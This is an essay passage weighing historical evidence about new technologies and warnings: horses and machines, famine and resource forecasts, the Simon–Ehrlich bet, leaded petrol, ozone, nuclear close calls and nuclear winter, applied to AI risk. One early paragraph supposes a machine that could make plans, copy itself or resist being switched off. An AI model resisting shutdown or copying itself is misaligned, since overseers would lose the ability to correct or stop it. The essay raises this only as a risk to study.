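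Earlier technology had increased demand for horses' work. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses had to haul them to and from the stations. The number of working horses in Britain peaked in 1901, more than 130 years after Watt's patent, at about 3.25 million by Clark's count in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). It had dropped below 2 million by 1924. Clark notes that there was always some wage at which employers would still have used horses, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feeding them. Someone who looked at the horse population in 1900 would have seen a century of growth alongside machines and no sign of the decline that followed.

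People differ from horses in ways that make the comparison much less alarming:

- **People take up new work.** Horses had little to offer except muscle. When machines took over physical work, people moved into jobs that needed judgement, conversation or dexterity. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to the economist David Autor and colleagues.
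- **People own assets.** If machines do more of the work, their owners receive the income, and those owners are people.
- **People vote.** They can tax the winners, pay pensions and change the law, as British workers did once they had the vote.

The first reply explains well why steam and electricity did not make human labour worthless, but it is weaker for a technology that could learn new jobs as quickly as people invent them. The second gives little reassurance to people who own almost nothing, and the poorer half of the world's adults hold only about 2 percent of its wealth. Voting could make up for that, but only in countries with real elections and only while voters control the government. Leontief's comparison is therefore a poor forecast for any technology that leaves people useful work, but it becomes more plausible if a technology leaves them none.

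### Machines without aims of their own

These cases are good evidence that a general-purpose technology can bring large average gains in the long run, often after decades of uneven results. They are also evidence that societies can repair some of the damage, as British towns did by building sewers. But the repairs took a long time, and societies had that time partly because the technologies spread slowly. A technology that spread as software, without anyone having to rebuild factories, could leave much less time to respond.

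In all these cases, people also made all the decisions. A steam engine stopped when nobody fed it coal, and an electric motor turned whatever machine its owner attached to it. Computers followed their programs, including any mistakes in them. When these technologies did great harm, as the cotton gin did, the harm came from how people chose to use them, and other people could oppose those choices. No engine or motor could make plans, copy itself or resist being switched off, so two centuries of experience with them provide almost no evidence about how well people could control a machine that could.

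## How earlier predictions of scarcity and disaster turned out

Optimists about AI also argue that because experts have wrongly predicted disaster many times, perhaps we should discount the experts who predict it now. The best-known failed predictions concern food and raw materials, and they were not all wrong for the same reason.

### Crookes and the wheat supply

The chemist William Crookes, in his *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), warned that Britain and other wheat-eating nations were in "deadly peril of not having enough to eat". His reasoning went as follows:

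1. The number of people who lived on bread had grown from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million. They needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat a year.
2. The last harvest had produced only 1,921 million. Stocks from earlier years had covered most of the gap, and they were nearly gone.
3. Farmers could add about 100 million acres of wheat at most. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that would feed the growing population until 1931.
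4. After that, yields would have to rise, which would take nitrogen. Raising the average to 20 bushels would use 12 million tons of Chilean nitrate a year, and the deposits would last about four years at that rate.

Crookes then proposed making nitrate from nitrogen in the air. He had used an electric current in his laboratory to burn nitrogen from the air, which produced nitric acid. He calculated that cheap electricity from Niagara Falls could make nitrate for £5 a ton, when Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. "It is the chemist who must come to the rescue", he told his audience. A Norwegian factory began making fertiliser with electric arcs in 1905, and the cheaper Haber-Bosch process followed.

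By 1931 the world had so much wheat that the price had collapsed and farmers were going bankrupt. Farmers had ploughed up new land in Canada, Argentina and Australia, and few of them used fertiliser on it, so synthetic fertiliser contributed little to the surplus. Crookes had also been almost certain that the United States would be importing wheat within a generation, and it still exports wheat today. But he was right that the supply of new land would run out and that further growth would depend on nitrogen from the air. He described a problem that people could solve and told them how, so it is misleading to call him a prophet of doom.

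At the time of the speech, people were already judging new warnings by their resemblance to old ones. Within days, The Spectator compared the speech to the economist William Stanley Jevons's "sensational predictions" of 1865 about a coal famine.

### The Population Bomb

Paul Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with his wife, Anne Ehrlich, though the publisher put only his name on it. In the opening lines they said that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". Later editions extended the period into the 1980s.

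The death rate fell instead, from 13 per thousand people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90. Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people. Ehrlich had also written that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's population had grown by more than 150 million by then, and the Green Revolution helped feed them.

Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, never accepted that he had been badly wrong. In 2009 he said the most serious flaw of *The Population Bomb* was being "much too optimistic about the future". He estimated that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. But that figure covers forty years rather than ten or twenty, and most of those people died because of poverty or war, while the world had enough food overall.

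Ehrlich's defenders also argue that his warning prompted people to act. The warning may have encouraged family planning, but plant breeders had released the new wheat and rice before the book came out. The defence also contradicts the book, in which Ehrlich wrote that no crash programme could prevent the deaths.

Ehrlich's mistake could have done great harm. He endorsed a proposal to stop sending food aid to countries he considered beyond help, including India, and supported compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children. Indian officials sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, many under pressure or by force. Ehrlich was one of many calling for population control, so he bears only part of the blame, but the episode shows that false alarms can do serious harm.

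### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to judge. The Club of Rome, a group of business people, officials and scientists, commissioned it from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Dennis Meadows. The team built a computer model, World3, that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources.

In the model's "standard run", which assumes no major change in policy, industry grows and uses up the resources that are easiest to extract, so it has to put more of its machinery and energy into extracting the rest. Eventually too little investment is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, farming declines because it depends on industry, and the death rate rises. This collapse comes in the twenty-first century. In another scenario, people limit population and consumption early enough to avoid it.

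The team also estimated how long known reserves would last. If reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they last:

years = ln(1 + r × s) / r

For petroleum, s was 31 years and r was 3.9 percent, which gives ln(2.21)/0.039 = 20 years. The team repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves:

| Resource | Years left at constant use | Years left if use keeps growing | The same with five times the reserves |
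|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 (until 1981) | 29 (until 2001) |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 (until 1992) | 50 (until 2022) |
| Lead | 26 | 21 (until 1993) | 64 (until 2036) |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 (until 2067) | 154 (until 2126) |

The world now produces about twice as much gold and oil as it did in 1972, when *The Limits to Growth* included a table of how long known reserves of such resources would last. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow when companies explore, when technology improves and when prices rise. Critics treat the table as a list of failed predictions. Defenders reply, correctly, that the book never offered the numbers as forecasts, although readers could easily take them that way.

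The date of the collapse in the standard run of *The Limits to Growth* has not passed, so it can't yet be counted as a failed prediction. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared thirty years of data with that run and found a close match. Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, reached a similar conclusion in 2020 and expected growth to stop within a couple of decades. A 2023 refit of the model still produced a collapse, with the peaks a few years later than in the original run.

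These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because population, industry and pollution rise together for decades in nearly every scenario, whether or not a collapse follows. Data from those decades cannot show which scenario we are in. Herrington found that the data fitted two scenarios about equally well, and in one of them new technology prevents the worst of the decline. The forecast also depends heavily on its assumptions, as researchers at the University of Sussex showed in 1973. Two American economists told Congress the same year that the team had assumed exponential growth in population and pollution but not in technology. We therefore cannot yet count *The Limits to Growth* as either a successful forecast or a false alarm.

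### The bet

Simon thought that people who predicted scarcity should bet on their predictions. Ehrlich had said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. In 1980 Simon challenged him in *Social Science Quarterly*, offering to bet up to $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any period longer than a year.

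Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at 29 September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 on 29 September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation. Tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound even without that adjustment. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, reflecting a 58 percent fall in the metals' value.

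Simon had taken the riskier side. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analyses the bet as a short sale, in which an investor profits if an asset loses value. Prices cannot fall below zero, so Simon could win at most $1,000, but his possible losses had no limit.

The timing of the bet also favored Simon. Metal prices were high in 1980, and a severe recession soon reduced demand. An international cartel that had been propping up the price of tin ran out of money in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent, and 59.5 percent of 25-year bets. The decade of the actual bet was one of the fifteen worst for him. The best was 1998 to 2008, when China was buying enormous quantities of metal.

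The 99 periods overlap, however. The decade from 1980 to 1990 shares nine years with the one from 1981 to 1991, so the data contain only about ten independent decades. In an earlier study that looked at the ten decades of the twentieth century separately, Simon won five of them and also the century as a whole. Both results are close to what chance would produce. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* (2025) still sides with Simon, arguing that the world produces far more metal than it used to and prices have barely changed. This is a better argument than the bet itself, because prices that change little over a century are hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's claim that shortages were close.

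Simon wanted to bet again, and Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on fifteen trends over the following decade, including global temperature, carbon dioxide, tropical forest, farmland per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon declined, saying it was as if he had predicted that athletes would run faster at the next Olympics and been offered a bet on the state of the track. The geographer Pierre Desrochers, the economist Vincent Geloso and the researcher Joanna Szurmak later checked the outcomes and found that Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15.

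*Truth Serum*, a blog post about their work, points out that anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible person would accept them. Simon also reasonably objected to some of the trends, since farmland per person can shrink when farmers grow more on each hectare. But carbon dioxide and lost forest are real harms that metal prices do not reflect. Both men could be right about their own measures, and neither set covers sudden disasters.

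### Time prices

Marian Tupy, who edits Human Progress, and the economist Gale Pooley proposed a different way to measure scarcity in their book *Superabundance* (2022). They divide the price of a good by hourly income, which gives the time someone has to work to buy it:

time price = money price / hourly income

If a kilogram of coffee costs $5 and a worker earns $10 an hour, its time price is 30 minutes. If coffee later costs $10 and the worker earns $40 an hour, the time price falls to 15 minutes, so coffee is easier to afford even though its price in dollars has doubled.

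Tupy and Pooley calculated that the average time price of 50 basic commodities fell by 71.6 percent between 1980 and 2018. The amount of work that bought one basket of these commodities in 1980 therefore bought 3.52 baskets in 2018 (1/0.284). They multiplied this by 1.71, the factor by which population grew, and concluded that resources had become about six times as abundant for humanity as a whole.

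Starting in 1980 raises the same problem here as in the bet, but Tupy and Pooley also calculated the time price of Ehrlich's five metals for American blue-collar workers from 1900 to 2018, and it fell by 89.2 percent. By this measure, the long-run trend strongly favors Simon's side.

The more serious objection is that a time price falls whenever wages rise, even if the resource has become no easier to find. If metals cost about the same after inflation as they did in 1900, higher wages account for nearly all of that 89.2 percent. Time prices are therefore a good measure of what workers can afford, but not of how much is left in the ground. They also describe an average worker, so they overstate the gain for people whose wages have lagged, and they leave out anything without a price, such as a stable climate or a wild fish population. Multiplying by population adds another assumption, since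 no individual can buy more metal merely because more people exist.

### Applying the record to AI

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the investor Marc Andreessen traced the fear that technology will destroy us to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Andreessen wrote that fire can burn down cities, but it also kept people warm and made civilisation possible. He thought people who fear AI are repeating an ancient mistake.

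Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument that month at the Munk Debate in Toronto. His examples were Socrates, who objected that writing would weaken people's memories; the Catholic Church, which feared it would lose control of doctrine because of the printing press; and people who thought train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that AI differs because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

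Andreessen and LeCun argue roughly that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, so people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. This would follow if the two had shown that people usually overestimate, but their examples are fire, writing, printing, trains and computers, which all turned out to be worth having. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter. The people who said hydrogen airships were too dangerous for passengers don't get mentioned, because they were right and the airships are no longer in use.

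One of LeCun's examples, printing, counts against him because the Church correctly predicted what it would do. Printing helped Martin Luther's ideas spread across Europe within weeks, and the Church lost control of doctrine in half the continent. Over a century of religious wars followed. Most people today would still choose to have printing despite these effects.

Looking only at technologies that turned out to be safe makes past warnings seem less accurate than they were. Suppose, for example, that people invent 100 technologies, of which 20 do serious harm. Critics warn about 16 of the harmful ones and 40 of the 80 safe ones. Someone who looks only at the safe technologies finds 40 warnings, all mistaken. The full record contains 56 warnings, of which 16, or 29 percent, were right.

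Optimists can fairly reply that 71 percent of the warnings in this example were wrong. Survivorship bias makes Andreessen's and LeCun's lists poor evidence, but a fair sample might still support their conclusion. The warnings are still useful, because a technology in the example that critics warned about has a 29 percent chance of being harmful, compared with 9 percent (4 out of 44) for one they did not warn about. Whether a 29 percent chance is reassuring depends on the harm, since most people would accept that chance of a rash from a food dye, but hardly anyone would accept it for a technology that might kill everyone.

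### The search for a fair sample

The largest collection of warnings that people should have heeded comes from the European Union's environment agency. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and an earlier volume from 2001 cover hazards such as asbestos, X-rays, lead and mad cow disease. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), an American network, the case studies address, among other things, when someone first gave a plausible warning and how society responded.

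This collection is no fairer than LeCun's list, because the 2001 volume includes only cases in which people ignored a warning and suffered for it. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, tried to correct this. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and found 88. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against scientific reviews. They counted it as a real false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent), that the suspected danger did not exist. Their case list breaks down like this:

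| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the matter | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting on the danger would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

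The other three false alarms were food irradiation, swine flu in 1976, and a maize disease that returned in 1971 but did much less damage than American officials expected.

Hansen and Tickner's count does not fully support their conclusion that false alarms are rare. Their definition, which requires government action, suits a study of regulation, but people can also be wrong about a danger when no government acts. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led British parents to refuse the vaccine. Some of the 32 unsettled cases may also have been false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that sorting the cases involves judgement too. They put the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the real dangers and left mad cow disease among the unsettled cases, although the disease had killed well over a hundred people.

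The count is more useful for judging the critics, because sceptics had picked out these 88 cases as false alarms and the danger was real in nearly a third of them. That is a good reason to check any list of failed warnings before relying on it. But neither collection is a random sample, so we still do not know what share of all warnings come true. Nearly all the cases also concern limited harms to health or the environment, so even a perfect success rate for such warnings would be a poor guide to warnings about human extinction.

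The 1976 swine flu scare shows why a false alarm can be reasonable. That January, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine before the government stopped the programme. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in one of every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients.

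The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 people in the United States and did about $7 billion in economic damage. If the vaccine could have prevented half the economic damage from a similar pandemic, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile even if the chance of one was only 1 in 26. Because a pandemic would probably not follow at those odds, such a decision will usually look wasteful afterwards, even when it was right.

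### Leaded petrol

Warnings about leaded petrol were right, and people ignored them for about fifty years. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died at a refinery in New Jersey where Standard Oil was making the compound, and dozens of others fell ill, some with violent hallucinations. Midgley, who had recently taken several weeks off to recover from lead poisoning, reassured reporters by washing his hands in the liquid and breathing its vapour for a minute.

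At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that leaded petrol would be everywhere before anyone noticed. A committee examined 252 men over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, but the lead industry funded most of that research for the next four decades.

Henderson had described the problem almost exactly. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. A 2022 study by Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had cost Americans alive in 2015 an average of 2.6 IQ points. Income and life expectancy rose throughout the decades when people were breathing the lead, so the damage did not show in the long-run averages. Herbert Needleman, whose research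 on children helped to end the use of lead in petrol, and David Gee wrote a chapter on the case for the European Environment Agency.

### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which became common in refrigerators and spray cans. They do not burn or poison people, so they seemed to be an ideal product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens when CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

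Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is unchanged after it destroys an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 of them. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

The chair of DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, reportedly dismissed as science fiction the theory that they damage the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but world production recovered. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent in a decade. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, in 1987, and later tightened it into a ban. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, and UN scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040.

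When people act on a correct warning, they prevent the event that would have proved it correct, so the outcome looks much the same as if the warning had been mistaken. The ozone layer is still there, and few people have noticed any harm, so someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the fuss was unnecessary. One of the books that Hansen and Tickner consulted had listed ozone depletion as a false alarm.

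When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, we can sometimes tell whether the prediction was wrong or the warning worked by working out what would have happened if no one had acted. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The result is credible because scientists have measured the chemical reactions, watched the Antarctic hole form, and seen chlorine decline since the ban. Ehrlich's defenders have no comparable evidence that his warning prevented a famine.

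The ozone case partly supports the optimists, because scientists found the danger, companies developed substitutes and governments cooperated. But people were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers could have used bromine, which destroys far more ozone per atom, instead of chlorine. If they had, Crutzen thought, the hole could have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, before chemists knew what to look for.

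### Reassurances that failed

Lists of failed predictions rarely include false reassurances. In 1989 a British government committee judged it most unlikely that mad cow disease would affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance and mostly left out the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and 178 people in Britain have died of it.

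Experts can also be too confident that a powerful technology is far away. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected to get useful power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London, and within weeks he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Because examples like these are hand-picked, they cannot show how often reassurances fail, just as LeCun's cannot show how often warnings fail. They do show that a leading expert's confidence did not rule out a danger that depended on an idea nobody had had yet.

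## Damage and near-disasters in the same period

Food supply and life expectancy rose during the twentieth century, which also included two world wars and several false alarms of nuclear attack. The wars barely change the long-run averages, and the false alarms do not appear in them.

### The world wars

The First World War killed between 15 and 22 million people, roughly 1 percent of humanity. The Second World War killed about 70 million, or about 12 million a year. The world's population had been growing by more than 20 million a year in the 1930s, so the war slowed its growth without reversing it.

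Deaths in the Second World War were very unevenly distributed. Poland lost about a sixth of its people. Nazi Germany murdered some six million Jews, about two-thirds of the Jews in Europe.

Industrial technology made mass killing easier. Railways kept millions of soldiers at the front for years, and later took Jews to the death camps. Factories made enough shells for artillery to cause more than half of the casualties on the Western Front. In March 1945, 279 American bombers burned down much of central Tokyo in one night and killed about 100,000 people. Five months later, a single bomber killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people in Hiroshima with one bomb. In 1961, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that released over 3,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

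People have also killed on a huge scale without modern industry. From 1850 to 1864, the Taiping Rebellion in China killed 20 million people or more, mostly through famine and disease, when the world had about 1.2 billion people. Pinker cites an estimate that wars, genocides and man-made famines caused 180 million deaths in the twentieth century, about 3 percent of all deaths. He argues that violence killed a larger share of people in many societies without governments, although some archaeologists think he chose unusually violent examples. If he is right, the average person's risk of a violent death fell while the worst possible war became far deadlier.

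### Nuclear close calls

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many people credit deterrence, the fear of retaliation. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a review for the London think tank Chatham House, contrasts that account with a series of "disturbing close calls". Sasan Aghlani, one of the four researchers, wrote in a 2015 article of the same name that they had documented 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were almost used inadvertently.

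The best-known case comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines to the area, each with one nuclear torpedo. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that all four could launch a nuclear attack without approval from central command, though former Soviet officers have given conflicting accounts of their orders.

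On 27 October American ships found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for days, and the temperature on board was above 45°C. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, the captain thought a war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other officers remembered the episode differently, and some doubted that the captain would have fired.

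American leaders did not know about the nuclear torpedoes or the around a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba. The troops might have used the short-range weapons if the United States had invaded, as President Kennedy's military advisers were recommending.

In the second famous case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the warning was about as likely to be real as false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the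 system misidentified as missile exhaust.

Other alarms had equally ordinary causes:

| Date | Cause of the alarm | How people recognised the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A simulated Soviet attack, meant for training, appeared on live American warning screens | Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing |
| June 1980 | A faulty computer chip made American screens show changing numbers of missiles | The numbers made no sense, and again the sensors had detected nothing |
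| January 1995 | Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket, because Norway's advance notice had not reached them | They tracked the rocket and saw that it was not heading for Russia |

### Whether the safeguards worked

These cases can be read as showing that the safeguards worked. Warning systems produce false alarms, so both superpowers used several kinds of sensor and required people to compare the readings. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have considered a nuclear strike based on one warning system. Governments also learned from their mistakes. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban crisis, and the American military moved its software tests to a separate site after the 1979 alarm.

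What counts as a close call also depends on who is judging. Witnesses can exaggerate, and a researcher looking for near-disasters may include cases that were several steps from disaster. Historians still disagree, for instance, about whether Soviet leaders seriously feared that a NATO exercise in November 1983 was cover for an attack.

The opposing interpretation is that people were lucky. According to the Taipei Times (2014), Lewis and colleagues found that "individual decisionmaking, often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance" had prevented launches on several occasions. An organisation cannot count on having an officer who disobeys at the right moment. Arkhipov could have been on one of the other three submarines. Secrecy also hides cases, particularly in China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so the true number may be higher than 13.

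The two sides disagree mainly about whether the safeguards could all fail together. Suppose three checks stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, one false alarm in a thousand gets through, but if they always fail together, one in ten does. In a crisis, when everyone already expects an attack, one officer's mistake makes the next officer more likely to make it too.

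The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence that the safeguards worked, because officers had other sensors and checked them. Petrov's case is mixed, since his superiors would have had radar to check but only minutes to decide. B-59 is the strongest evidence of fragility, because nobody aboard the submarine could check anything with the outside world. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented the explosion.

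Even if nuclear deterrence has prevented a third world war, it has done so by making the worst possible outcome worse. Chatham House (2022) argues that a turbulent security environment has since made nuclear decisions more complex and uncertain.

### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, so the ground would cool and crops would fail.

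In 2022 a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. They compared several wars, all but the largest between India and Pakistan:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | People killed directly | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
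| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest of these wars, calories from major crops fall by 7 percent, more than in any year since FAO's records began in 1961. In the largest, mainly between the United States and Russia, they fall by about 90 percent, and farmland cools by nearly 15°C at the worst point. Famine would kill about 4 percent of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion after the smallest war, and about 14 percent after the next smallest, which is enough for a global catastrophe.

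These death tolls depend on several assumptions about how people would respond:

- Countries stop trading food, and everyone has used up the stored food by the end of the first year.
- People eat half of the grain that they now feed to animals.
- Within each country, as many people as possible receive 1,911 kcal a day, and the rest receive nothing.
- Farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and nobody produces alternative foods such as seaweed on a large scale.

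The death toll depends heavily on how food is shared. With 47 million tonnes of soot, farmers would still produce enough for everyone if people ate all the feed crops, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. The same harvest could mean 2.5 billion deaths from hunger or almost none. Neither extreme is likely, but past famines give little reason to expect equal sharing. The death estimates are also too low because they leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and crop damage from extra ultraviolet light.

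Some of the modeled wars are also larger than present arsenals suggest. India and Pakistan have roughly 350 warheads between them, and most estimates put the yields well below 100 kilotons. The estimates of more than 2 billion deaths therefore assume a war that the two countries probably could not fight today. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes a baseline of 2,000 warheads for a large war between major powers, which is less than half the number in the table. It also suggests that countries would use about 50 percent of their weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would use all of them.

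Scientists disagree most about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that published studies largely agree that a great deal of soot there would cool the world substantially, but conflict on whether so much would rise that high. Modern cities contain different materials from the ones that burned in 1945, and an explosion can bury fuel under rubble as well as set it alight. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, which supports one step of the theory. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table.

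In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional nuclear war and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter. University scientists objected that the simulated suburb contained too little to burn. Ross points out that scientists have divided by institution on this question since the 1980s, and that severe cooling would undermine any plan to strike first, because the attacker would starve too. Ross clearly sympathises with the university scientists. The weapons laboratories' interests are a reason to check their work, but they do not settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report on nuclear winter in 2027.

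The National Academies committee found that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and human behaviour, and that it accumulates from one step to the next. A death toll of 5 billion is therefore possible under stated assumptions, but much less certain than the model's precise figures imply. Even that toll would leave more than a billion people alive, and the model predicts that Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most countries. The model does not estimate whether the survivors could rebuild.

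### The 1977 influenza

Modern biology helped end smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. It also enabled researchers to start an epidemic by accident, as they probably did in 1977.

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northern China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 25, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957, when H1N1 stopped circulating in humans. A common estimate is that the pandemic killed 700,000 people, which makes it mild compared with those of 1918 and 1957.

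The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it passes between people, so a virus that had spread unnoticed for 25 years should have been very different. The simplest explanation is that it had been stored in a freezer during that time. Scientists have also suggested that it survived in natural ice or an unknown animal host, but have found little evidence for either.

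It is less clear how the virus got out. The biosecurity researchers Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and considered a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial that went wrong, and a deliberate release. They thought the vaccine trial most likely. The virus appeared in several places within a short time, which fits a trial better than a single leak, and some early samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened vaccine strains do. The American virologist Peter Palese also reported that a leading Chinese scientist had told him about a trial involving several thousand military recruits. There is strong evidence that people were involved, but the evidence for how is only suggestive, because nobody has published records of such a trial and Chinese and Soviet laboratories denied responsibility at the time.

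If a vaccine trial caused the pandemic, it would have done so as part of an effort to prevent one. The 1976 swine flu scare may have contributed by renewing interest in vaccines against H1N1.

In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and the United States announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for. Critics warned that an escape of the altered virus could be far worse than the one in 1977, because hardly anyone would have immunity.

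### The environmentalist's paradox

Unlike war and pandemics, environmental damage can build up for decades while living standards rise. Scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research track it with planetary boundaries, which are limits on nine kinds of pressure on the planet. They base these limits on conditions in the Holocene, the fairly stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. The boundary for carbon dioxide, for example, is 350 parts per million, and the air now contains more than 420.

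People have crossed seven of the nine boundaries, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists where each one stands:

| Zone | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, loss of living nature, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, synthetic chemicals and other new substances |
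| Increasing risk | Land use, fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Safe | Ozone layer, airborne particles |

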